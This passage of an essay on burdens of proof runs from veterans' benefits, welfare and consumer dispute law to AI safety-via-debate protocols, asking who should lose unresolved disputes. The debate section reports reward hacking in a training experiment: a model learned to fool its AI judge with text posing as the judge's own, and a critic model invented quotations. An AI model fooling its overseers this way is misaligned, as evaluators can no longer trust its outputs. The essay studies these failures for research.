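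The main weakness of a tie rule is that it takes effect only after the adjudicator has weighed the evidence and admitted that the result is close. Judge Reyna pointed this out in his partial dissent in *Lynch*. If a VA adjudicator privately thinks a case is close but decides against the veteran, the adjudicator can write that the evidence was persuasive and never mention how close it was. How often adjudicators admit to a tie is an empirical question, but the rule gives them no reason to do so.

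Legislators could require the adjudicator to state how close the case was and why the losing side's best evidence fell short. Jackson's approach would add an independent check. Neither would help much if the reviewer cannot follow a technical file. She would probably rely on outward signs, such as which expert had seen more of the records. The Board reasonably relied partly on that in Bufkin's case, but in a software dispute it would favour the operator's expert nearly every time.

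### Why injured workers lost a similar rule

The "true doubt" rule that the US Supreme Court struck down in 1994 applied only when the evidence was exactly balanced, so it was narrower than the veterans' rule. The judge who heard the claim of Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, used the rule to find that he had black lung disease and was totally disabled by it.

The veterans' rule stands because Congress wrote it into a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on the party seeking an order unless another statute provides otherwise. The Department of Labor could cite only its own regulation, which recorded that Congress wanted miners to have "the benefit of all reasonable doubt". In *Greenwich Collieries*, the US Supreme Court found this too vague to displace the Act because it did not mention burdens of proof. The Court also reasoned that if the department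 could choose who bore the burden of persuasion, every other agency could too, although the Act was meant to make their procedures uniform. Claimants kept the presumptions that Congress and the department had already given them.

Justice Souter, dissenting with two others, argued that Congress had meant only the burden of production. In his view, who should bear the risk of doubt is a question of policy and fairness that varies with the kind of case. The department had applied the rule to harbour workers for more than 50 years, and some courts had defended it on the ground that employers were better able to bear the cost of a mistake. He also quoted a 1972 Senate report, which said doubts should be resolved in the miner's favour "in the absence of definitive medical conclusions". That reasoning covers cases where nobody can know the answer, as well as those where the evidence is evenly balanced.

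The majority decided only that the department lacked the power to favour claimants in a tie, not that doing so was unwise. The same reading of the Act could help someone facing a bill. If the Act governs the hearing and an agency must ask the tribunal for a repayment order, the agency loses a tie because it is the party seeking the order.

### Payments that continue until a hearing

A person can also need protection before anybody weighs the evidence. In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that the family no longer qualified. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, but could not speak to that official or question witnesses. Recipients could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, and those who won received back pay. Juan DeJesus lost his payments for refusing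 treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs.

The Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) held that the Constitution requires a hearing before welfare payments stop. The recipient must be able to speak in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. The official who decides must be impartial, rely only on the evidence at the hearing and give reasons. Later back pay cannot undo an eviction, and the Court's main reason for requiring the hearing first was that stopping payments too early might take away "the very means by which to live while he waits".

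Protection begins when the agency proposes to end the payments and the recipient requests a hearing. It lasts until the decision, for which the Court set no deadline. The Court accepted seven days' notice as generally sufficient but said that fairness might sometimes require more.

The Court conceded that the state would probably never recover payments made to ineligible people in the meantime, because they would have no money to repay it. It thought prompt hearings could keep the cost down. But New York's rules already required officials to hold a post-termination hearing within 10 working days of a request and to issue a decision within another 12, and the parties agreed that officials did not meet those limits.

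Justice Black raised a more serious objection in his dissent. He knew of no other situation in which the law made someone keep paying, without any security, a claimant who could not repay the money. He predicted that a government unable to stop payments quickly would investigate exhaustively before starting them, so that many people would "never get on the rolls". Any rule that protects people already in a system could plausibly have this effect on those trying to get in, but an agency can also respond by deciding cases faster.

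The Court soon limited the principle. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because disabled workers do not have to be poor to receive them, and partly because such cases usually depend on doctors' reports, which makes a hearing less useful. An agency could make the second argument about a dispute over computer records. Congress later let disabled workers keep receiving payments during an appeal, but they may have to repay the money if they lose, so provisional protection can create a new overpayment.

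### Disputed bank and credit records

American consumer law gives short-term protection in disputes with private companies. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and cash machines, the Fair Credit Billing Act covers credit cards, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the files that credit bureaus keep on borrowers.

| Dispute | What triggers the protection | Time limit | What happens in the meantime or at the end |
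|---|---|---|---|
| A debit or cash withdrawal | The customer reports it within 60 days of the statement, and the bank needs more than 10 business days to investigate | Usually 45 days, but 90 for new accounts, foreign transactions and card purchases in shops | The bank credits the disputed money to the account, and takes it back if it finds no error |
| A charge on a credit card bill | The customer writes to the card company within 60 days of the bill | Two billing cycles, and at most 90 days | The company cannot try to collect the disputed amount |
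| An entry in a credit report | The consumer tells the bureau that the entry is inaccurate or incomplete | 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time | The bureau must correct or delete an entry that is wrong or that it cannot verify |

Suppose someone withdraws $600 from a customer's account without her permission. Under the first of these Acts, she gets the money back after about two weeks, even if the bank is still investigating. The bank faces less risk than New York did because it can take the credit back from her account, though it will still lose some money to customers who make false reports, spend the credit and disappear. If the dispute reaches court, the bank also has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer, so Congress combined provisional protection with a reversed burden of proof.

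The credit-report rule is closer to a final default. If a lender does not answer the bureau's inquiry, the bureau must delete the entry, whether or not the debt was real. The bureau can restore it only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then tell the consumer within five business days. The deadline makes lenders respond, but responding is easy. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), someone had run up debts on cards taken out in a student's name. She told the bureau, whose clerks asked the card companies whether the details matched their records. The bureau kept the entries because the details matched, but the card companies' records contained the same fraudulent debts. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find this check inadequate, because verifying an entry may require looking beyond the company that supplied it.

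If a rule deletes whatever an operator cannot verify, the protection it gives depends on what counts as verification. If an operator can verify an entry by repeating what its system already shows, the rule helps when a file is lost or a lender is careless, but not when the software is wrong. The rule can also attract many unfounded disputes, although a credit bureau may refuse to investigate one that it reasonably considers frivolous.

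### Paying in proportion to the odds

Courts can also divide the loss. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy injured his hip in a fall, a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall alone would have caused the disability, and awarded the boy a quarter of full damages, £11,500 out of £46,000. The House of Lords overturned the award because the fall had probably caused the disability by itself, so the boy received nothing for it.

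Some American courts make proportional awards. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor in Massachusetts had missed the signs of a patient's stomach cancer. The jury put the patient's chance of survival at the time of the mistake at 37.5% and full damages for his death at $875,000, so the award for the lost chance was $328,125. To receive it, the patient's family still had to prove, on the ordinary standard, that the doctor was negligent and that the negligence reduced the patient's chance of survival. The award is final, so the only time limit is the ordinary deadline for suing.

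Suppose 100 patients were in Hotson's position. The delay disabled 25 of them, and the other 75 would have been disabled anyway. The hospital's mistakes caused £1.15 million of harm, but under the Lords' rule it pays nothing. Under a proportional rule, it pays each patient £11,500, which adds up to £1.15 million, but the 25 receive £34,500 too little and the 75 receive £11,500 too much.

Together, these errors leave £1.725 million with the wrong party, compared with £1.15 million if the hospital pays nobody. For any probability p, proportional awards leave a share 2p(1 − p) of the money with the wrong party. This is never smaller than the share misplaced by a simple "more likely than not" rule, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

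Defenders of proportional awards can reply that if the hospital always escapes liability when the odds are below even, it has no financial reason to prevent such delays, however many patients they harm. The size of each error also matters, because losing £46,000 may well be more than four times as bad as losing £11,500. These are good arguments where a defendant's negligence exposes many people to a similar risk and doctors have survival statistics from which to estimate p.

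Proportional awards can also leave victims worse off. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer who had negligently exposed a worker to asbestos pay damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. If some employers had gone out of business without insurance, the worker or his family lost those shares of the damages. Within three months Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue.

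### What these rules would do in the overpayment example

In the invented example, the reviewer understood 700 people's cases, and a tie rule copied from the veterans' statute would help those whose cases she found close. It would not help the other 300, 120 of whom owed nothing, because she never found the evidence in their cases to be evenly balanced.

To help them, legislators would have to word the rule so that it applies whenever a reviewer cannot tell who is right, whatever the reason. The reviewer would then cancel all 300 debts, 180 of them wrongly. In these cases the tie rule would have the same result as full reversal. The two would still differ when a person sent in nothing, because that person would lose under the tie rule unless the agency's own evidence was doubtful.

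A provisional rule could work like the one for credit cards. If the person asked for a review within 30 days of the agency's letter and identified the disputed payments, the agency could not collect the debt or deduct it from her current benefits until it reached a decision. If it did not decide within 90 days, it would have to cancel the debt. The agency would risk less than New York did in *Goldberg*, because it would be delaying collection rather than continuing to pay benefits.

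Suppose the agency uses the 90 days to send the 300 files to specialists, who correctly settle 200, finding that 80 people owe nothing and 120 owe the money. They cannot settle the other 100, and 40 of those people in fact owe nothing. Suppose also that a tenth of the paused debts can never be collected. After the pause, the agency must still choose a final default for the 100 unsettled cases.

The agency could instead charge each of the 300 people 60% of the debt at once, because 60% of them owe it. In the table, a is again the harm of wrongly charging somebody a full debt and b the harm of wrongly excusing one, with b set to 1. The last row assumes that harm to a person rises with the square of the sum, so wrongly paying 60% of a debt does 36% as much harm as wrongly paying all of it.

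| Rule for the 300 cases | Cost if a/b = 1 | Cost if a/b = 1.5 | Cost if a/b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone repays at once | 120 | 180 | 240 |
| The agency cancels every debt at once | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Pause, then the last 100 repay | 58 | 78 | 98 |
| Pause, then the agency cancels the last 100 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Everyone pays 60%, harm in line with the sum | 144 | 180 | 216 |
| Everyone pays 60%, harm rising with the square | 115 | 137 | 158 |

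The pause does best because the specialists find the right answer in most of the cases. Without them, the pause would delay 300 decisions by three months and lose some debts.

Charging everyone 60% helps only if small losses do much less harm than large ones. The percentage would also be hard to justify, since a sample of 50 files would be consistent with any charge from about 46% to 74%. The policy also differs morally from the medical cases, because the doctor in *Matsuyama* had been negligent, whereas the agency would knowingly charge 120 people who have done nothing wrong and owe nothing. Someone who owes the full amount would get a 40% discount for raising a dispute that the reviewer cannot follow.

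The table leaves out the specialists' pay. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the pause saves the equivalent of 62 debts across 300 files, so it is worthwhile if examining a file costs less than about a fifth of the average debt. At a ratio of 1.5, the limit rises to a little over a third. For a disputed debt of $200, these limits allow about $40 to $72 of a specialist's time, which is probably not enough to work out why the software produced the figure.

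## Who loses an unresolved debate between two AI systems

An AI system could study a disputed file for far less than a specialist would charge, but a reviewer who doesn't understand the software can't tell whether the AI system's report on it is right. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have been working on a possible solution in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model.

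A debate protocol is the set of rules for a debate between two AI systems. It must include a rule for who wins when the judge cannot tell who is right, and that rule works as a burden of persuasion.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge might, for example, pick the one that "said the most useful true thing". The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

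"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then needs to know only whether Bob is right about the passport, not everything about both places. If Alice switches to Hawaii instead of answering Bob, she should lose.

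The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system can show the judge what is wrong with its opponent's false statements, so an unrefuted statement is probably true. The natural default is then to let unrefuted arguments stand.

In a debate about how many primes there are below a million, the judge may only have to check one number. Suppose Alice states the total and how many are below half a million. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one of the halves, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. But Bob has to know at every step which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues assumed in their mathematical analysis that both systems had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always tell.

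Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a judge who will hear only a limited number of facts. An honest system can lose under such a judge when the question is whether everything on a list is true. Suppose the list has ten facts, each as likely to be true as false, and the judge will hear five statements from each side. All ten facts are true. The honest system reveals five of them while its opponent talks about something else. The judge then gives the other five a 1 in 32 chance of all being true, so the honest system loses even though its opponent has not shown any fact on the list to be false. A dishonest system can also stall by raising a plausible problem that takes several turns to answer.

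The paper's basic model settles ties at random. The paper also mentions that a judge could be allowed to ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate. That works for a researcher, who can discard the question, but an adjudicator who ignores the debate must still decide the case, such as whether somebody has to repay a debt.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people played the debate game. They changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words. But they found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

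They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. No known method can find those primes in a practical amount of time, although a quick test proves that they exist. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater reports the result of the test and proves in two steps that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and also argues in two steps:

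1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that one of these steps is false but not which one, because reliably identifying it would mean being able to find the factors. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range into smaller ranges, which doesn't help the honest debater. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming to know that one step is wrong but not which one.

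In both cases, the judge therefore sees one debater defend a complicated argument while the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. Every step she checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof about a test would be easy to find, whereas a prime factor of a 617-digit number is not. They were more worried by the physics questions they had been using, about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all of these questions that nobody could distinguish from honest ones.

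A rough strategy for the dishonest debater is to choose a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, assert it, build on it, and repeat the process many times. If its answer is wrong, it ends up with enough false premises to defend the answer easily, and each premise sounds like something an honest debater would say.

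In Hay and Spier's example of the unplayed videotape, the court could draw a conclusion from the defendant's silence because the defendant had the tape. Similarly, a judge can learn something from an opponent's failure to refute an argument only if the opponent could have found the flaw. When the argument is obfuscated, the opponent cannot find the flaw, and the judge often has no way of knowing this.

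### Why both simple defaults fail

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and the judge has time to check ten. All ten will be correct if the argument is honest, but they will also be correct 99% of the time if it has one flaw in an unknown place. In Kaplow's terms, ten clean checks have a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and the judge would have to check 950 steps to reach a ratio of 20. She learns almost nothing from ten checks, so the default decides the case.

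| Default | Long honest argument for a true claim | Obfuscated argument for a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| An argument stands unless the opponent refutes it | Wins, correctly | Wins, wrongly |
| An argument falls unless the judge can verify it | Loses, wrongly | Loses, correctly |

The first default rewards anyone who can follow the recipe. An AI system trained under it would have a reason to learn obfuscation. Under the second default, an opponent can defeat any long argument by saying that it contains a mistake somewhere, so only arguments short enough to check in full can win. When Barnes and Christiano had drawn less than half of the honest argument in their examples, they already had around 30 claims. To favour the honest debater on one of these claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

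They concluded that a judge can trust an argument that is small enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or one that is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless the argument has many flaws. Both later protocols use robustness to decide who should lose.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what each side has to do. (The protocol dates from 2025, and a corrected version followed in July 2026.) Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the mistake in her argument and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

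1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of these claims is to be true.
4. Alice picks one claim for the next round and may say that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge directly.

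Alice scores points when she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the number depends on the size of his error. In the middle rounds, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with what his new probabilities imply about it. In the last round, it compares his probability with the human's judgement. Alice also gets a small number of points at the start if Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses as many points as Alice gains.

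Suppose Alice defends a false claim that rests on ten smaller claims, all of which must be true. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each part a probability of 90%. Alice starts with no points. If she picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 points. One time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9 points, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the flaw is.

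Alice has to point to a mistake, so Bob wins if neither side can find one. This reverses the 2018 game, where Bob had to find the mistake in Alice's argument.

A protocol is sound if false claims lose, and complete if true claims can win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this protocol is sound on average, which still allows mistakes on individual questions. They show that for any given way Alice argues, some Bob exists who can match her without using much more computing power. But the proof gives no usable way to find him, because constructing him requires already knowing the true answers. The computing power in the proof also multiplies by about eight for each extra claim in a round, so the proof works only if Alice divides each question into only a few parts.

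### What stability requires, and which true claims lose

Alice's burden would be unfair if a dishonest Bob could exploit it. Suppose her claim rests on 100 links that must all hold, and they all do. Bob says that exactly one is broken and that each is equally likely to be the one. He has given a true claim a probability of zero, but because he has given each link a 99% chance of holding, Alice wins only 0.01 of a point whichever link she picks.

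Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most a small ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The 100-link argument has ρ = 100, because lowering the probability of every link from 100% to 99% can lower the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 0%.

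One example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a certain drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob would have to reject a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he must still doubt each supporting study by 25%. This gives ρ = 4, and Alice can win a quarter of a point by picking any supporting study. The points on offer grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so her gain when she finally catches Bob outweighs her earlier losses.

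The designers set the required level of stability, ρ, in advance. Alice can lose with a true claim if every argument she can find for it is less stable than ρ. She needs only one stable argument, so a claim may survive even if most arguments for it are fragile. Claims that depend on mathematical proofs are the most obvious ones to lose, because one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those proofs instead.

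The main theorem in the first version of the paper had an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one smaller claim given the others), but the proof needed the overall probability of each claim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and are co-authors on the July 2026 version.

Researchers disagree about how far the protocol solves the problem Barnes and Christiano raised. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "avoiding" in their title, but in their abstract they claim only to "mitigate" the problem. On the favourable view, a dishonest prover can no longer expect to win by obfuscation, but some true claims lose as a result.

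Sceptics reply that a judge could always protect herself by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The harder question in 2020 was how to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the new protocol cannot do this for unstable arguments.

The sceptics seem right about the original question, but the protocol is better than blanket rejection because it lets long arguments win if they are stable. How much that matters depends on how often people, or AI systems, can find a stable argument for what they know. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justifiably confident because of experience they could never explain step by step to a layperson. An experienced caseworker may see at once that two income records belong to different people, yet struggle to prove it to someone who has never seen such records.

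### Losing because the argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol. Alice again answers yes or no and divides the question into smaller claims, but now she says whether each claim is true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. This repeats until a human judges a single claim, and Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

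Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and Alice says that 66 do. If most of them actually don't, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, picking one of the 66 at random gives him at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than a quarter, of finding a mistake.

To apply this beyond simple majorities, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight. He keeps the sum of all the weights as low as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This minimum sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it is also written ρ because it measures the same thing as stability. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. Bob then picks claims with probabilities proportional to their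 weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false claims have a total weight of at least 1, so his chance of picking one is at least 1/ρ.

Defending one paper may in turn require 99 smaller claims, and each of those another 99. With three such levels, there are 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a 1/4 chance of following a lie correctly at each level, his chance of catching Alice in a single run is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. Repeating the debate about 190 times gives him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Each run ends with one human judgement, so this takes about 190 judgements, compared with nearly a million to check every claim at the bottom.

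The next table shows how quickly this advantage disappears as Alice's majority shrinks, assuming that the arguments at all three levels are equally fragile. The chance for 66 papers is rounded down to 1/4.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Chance that one check finds a false one | Chance over three levels | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
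| 66 of 99 | 17 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 | About 190 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 770 | About 2,300 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |

If Alice claims that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error reverses the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, he doesn't have to, because Alice loses. If the designers set the limit at ρ = 4, she must claim at least 66 papers. If she honestly reports 60, she loses even though she is right, unless she can find a sturdier argument. The limit thus acts like a higher standard of proof, under which a bare majority of the evidence is not enough.

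The limit also restricts arguments in which every link must hold. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, such an argument can have at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 links. An argument that one benefit payment was too high could easily fit, but a proof that a large program ran correctly through 10,000 steps could not.

This protocol has advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers every question rather than an average. Bob's honest strategy works whatever Alice does and doesn't require him to estimate anything about the claims. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run.

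Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask the human questions can do much better. In the example with a chance of 1/64, any such protocol needs at least 58 human judgements to be right 95% of the time, whichever answer is true. For the claim that rests on 50 papers, it needs at least 112,500. A better-designed debate of this kind would therefore not remove the difficulty with fragile claims.

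In the mathematics, the human's answers at the bottom are correct by definition. If the human instead made random mistakes in 1% of judgements, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. Counting losses would help only a little, because an honest Alice would lose about two runs on average and a dishonest Alice about five.

### The burden in a judge's instructions

Neither of these papers includes an experiment with real AI systems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model with a much simpler debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker, fixed model decides who wins. The same model plays both Alice and Bob, and training rewards it for winning.

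The judge must name Alice the winner if her final answer is correct and Bob if it is wrong. The instructions contain no rule for a judge who cannot tell, but two of them affect who loses. If Alice relies on an advanced result without proving it in full, the judge must treat her solution as incorrect, though the judge may accept any result from a typical undergraduate course without proof. This puts a burden of production on Alice when she uses advanced results. In Alice's favor, the judge must be wary of Bob's criticism because his job is to find flaws even in a correct solution.

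The researchers ask the judge eight times and average the votes. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, so a divided vote splits the reward, much as a court does when it awards damages in proportion to the probability that a claim is true. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws and, separately, using a critic that did not learn. They report that neither did better than training without a critic, but they don't give enough detail to show what effect the draws had.

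The comparison model only had to convince the judge, with no Bob to criticise it. It soon learned to fool the judge, for instance by writing text made to look as if it came from the judge or Bob. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions did this. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. At its best, the debate-trained model answered 74.7% of new problems correctly, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

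The gain of two percentage points is modest, and all the problems had answers a computer could check. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse. This matters because people who train a model without an answer key cannot tell when to stop.

Bob's behaviour shows how easily the burden of proof can shift in practice. When his criticisms had no length limit, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. His standard instructions were to confirm any correct solution. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded because conceding earned him nothing. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply reduced the damage.

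### Whose claim is it?

Both theoretical protocols put the burden of proof on Alice, so the outcome of a dispute about a person can depend on which side plays Alice. Suppose an agency says it overpaid a woman $5,200 in benefits. If the agency's AI advocate is Alice and claims that the woman owes the debt, an argument that is too fragile fails and she keeps the money. If the woman's own advocate is Alice and claims that she was eligible, the same doubts about the same file count against her and she has to pay.

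The wording of a claim can matter even when the same side makes it. To show that the woman was overpaid in a particular fortnight, the agency's advocate must establish all four facts about her payments, her earnings and the rules. To show that she was not overpaid, her advocate needs only one of these to fail. But if the question is whether she was eligible, her advocate may have to prove every condition of entitlement, such as her address, her savings and her efforts to find work. The outcome in *Kerr* also depended on whether a rule was a condition of entitlement or an exception.

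Having a neutral AI system play Alice, who chooses whether to answer yes or no in both protocols, may not make the outcome fairer. She would presumably pick the answer she could defend with a stable argument. If neither answer has one, she loses whichever she picks, and her defeat gives the adjudicator no information about the debt. If an agency ruled for the opposite answer whenever she lost, her choice between two indefensible answers would decide the case.

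A better approach would be to hold the debate twice. The agency's advocate first has to prove that the debt is owed, and then the woman's advocate has to prove that it is not. If only one claim survives, that side wins. If both survive, the judging has gone wrong, and a person should look at the file. If neither survives, nobody has shown who is right, and a default that legislators have chosen openly should apply. Kovařík and Carey suggest a similar check, which is to swap the speaking order. If that changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

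Holding two debates would double the cost, and if both the claim and its opposite failed in all 300 unresolved overpayment cases, the agency would still need a default for all of them. But it would know which cases the default was deciding, and the choice of default would no longer be hidden in the wording of a question.

### Training an AI system and deciding a case

Researchers designed these defaults mainly for training, where a mistaken loss does little harm. If Alice loses with a true claim, the model gets a misleading lesson on one question out of many thousands, and no one loses money. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can reasonably say that stability matters only for "usefulness, not safety", because by safety they mean that false claims should not win. For a person Alice represents, losing with a true claim may be the more dangerous mistake, because that person could lose rent money. The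 formula b/(a + b) would then give a lower threshold than the designers had in mind.

Training can also use results that would not work as verdicts. If Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice is right, and his estimates are accurate on average, she receives about 30% of her opening reward. Over many debates, this trains her to give answers that are more likely to be true, but an adjudicator who has to decide a single case is left with only a probability.

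The same applies to catching lies. A 1 in 64 chance of being caught is enough to discourage a model from lying if it goes through a great many debates and the penalty is large. But an adjudicator who held one such debate about one woman's benefits would let a false claim through up to 63 times out of 64. To be 95% sure of catching it, the adjudicator would need the 190 runs, each with its own judgement.

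Irving and colleagues point out that a trained system can give its answer without a debate. An agency could therefore use a debate-trained model to decide cases without a claimant seeing any argument or default. The default used in training might still influence her case. A model that had learned that complicated claims lose might avoid making them, even when her eligibility really was complicated. She would then need a right to challenge the answer, with a separate rule about who loses if the challenge cannot be resolved.

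If the agency does hold a debate in each case, a human reviewer spending two minutes on each of the 190 judgements would need more than six hours, which is far too long for a $200 debt. An AI judge would have to make most of them, and the woman's protection would then depend on whether that judge applied the default it was given.

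## Does the threat of losing by default bring out the evidence?

Supporters of putting the burden of proof on operators expect operators to disclose their records as a result. The EU's Court of Justice hoped that employers like Danfoss would make their pay systems transparent once they risked losing by default. Since the 1990s, economists have used models of lawsuits to work out when a party would respond this way. Banks and social media platforms have also faced such rules, so their conduct can be compared with the models' predictions.

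### When the best default brings out nothing

In *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997), Hay asked why courts ever put the burden on the person who sues. The usual answer is that lawsuits are expensive, so whoever starts one should justify it. Hay replied that a lawsuit takes two parties, because the defendant could have avoided it by paying. He then gave a stronger argument for putting the burden on the defendant.

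Suppose an operator has wrongly charged 100 people $100 each, and all of them take their refund claims to a hearing. Each case has a file that shows who is right. Both sides know what it contains, and either can produce it for $10. If the claimants have the burden of proof, all 100 produce their files and win, at a total cost of $1,000. If the operator has the burden, it gains nothing by producing files that prove it wrong, so all 100 claimants win by default and nobody spends anything on evidence.

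People whom the operator charged correctly do not sue under either rule, because they know they would lose. Under these assumptions, the reversed burden gives the right result every time without the court ever seeing a file. The threat of losing by default affects who wins only by affecting who sues. If an operator defaults in every case, the rule may therefore be working perfectly, or the operator may not care whether it loses.

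### Claimants who are unsure, and claims that settle

Hay's result depends on both assumptions, and he dropped each in turn. If the parties do not know whether they are right, the one with the burden will produce evidence only when its estimated chance of winning, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of the evidence. A claimant without the burden spends almost nothing, so she will sue however small her chance of winning.

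Suppose another 100 people suspect that the operator overcharged them, and each correctly estimates the chance at 5%. If the operator has the burden, they all sue. The operator is fairly confident, so it produces all 100 files for $1,000, and the five people it overcharged get their money back. If the claimants have the burden, nobody sues, because the evidence would cost each of them $10 and be worth $5 on average. The five then lose $100 each. Putting the burden on claimants is cheaper in money, at $500 against $1,000, but putting it on the operator is better if wrongly refusing someone does more than twice as much harm as the lost money alone.

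Settlement causes a different problem because it gives people with false claims a reason to sue. Suppose again that both sides know who is right, but they can now make a deal before the hearing. An operator with the burden of proof would have to spend $10 to defeat a claim it knows is false, so it would pay up to $10 to settle. If the two sides usually split the difference, each person with a false claim collects $5.

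When claimants bear the burden of proof, those with true claims lose money. A claimant who must spend $10 to win $100 will accept any settlement above $90, and on average she settles for $95, so 100 such claimants lose $500 in total. If the operator had the burden, it would lose the same amount to 100 false claims. If the two losses are equally bad, the burden should go back to the claimants once more than half of the claims are false.

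Hay concluded that claimants should normally bear the burden of proof, because only a small share of the disputes that could reach a court involve a good claim. He gave four possible reasons to shift it to the defendant: the claimant is probably right, her evidence costs more than the defendant's, she has more at stake, or a mistake against her does more harm.

In Hay and Spier's model, which leaves settlement aside, each side produces evidence only if it has the burden and is right. The cheaper rule therefore gives the burden to the side with the smaller product of its chance of being right and its cost of proving it. Suppose that 40% of the people who dispute an overpayment are right. A woman disputing one would spend $60 getting old payslips from a former employer, while the agency could demand them for $20. Giving her the burden costs 0.4 × $60 = $24 on average, and giving it to the agency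 costs 0.6 × $20 = $12. If she already has the payslips and can send them for $10, the average cost of giving her the burden falls to $4, so she should have it.

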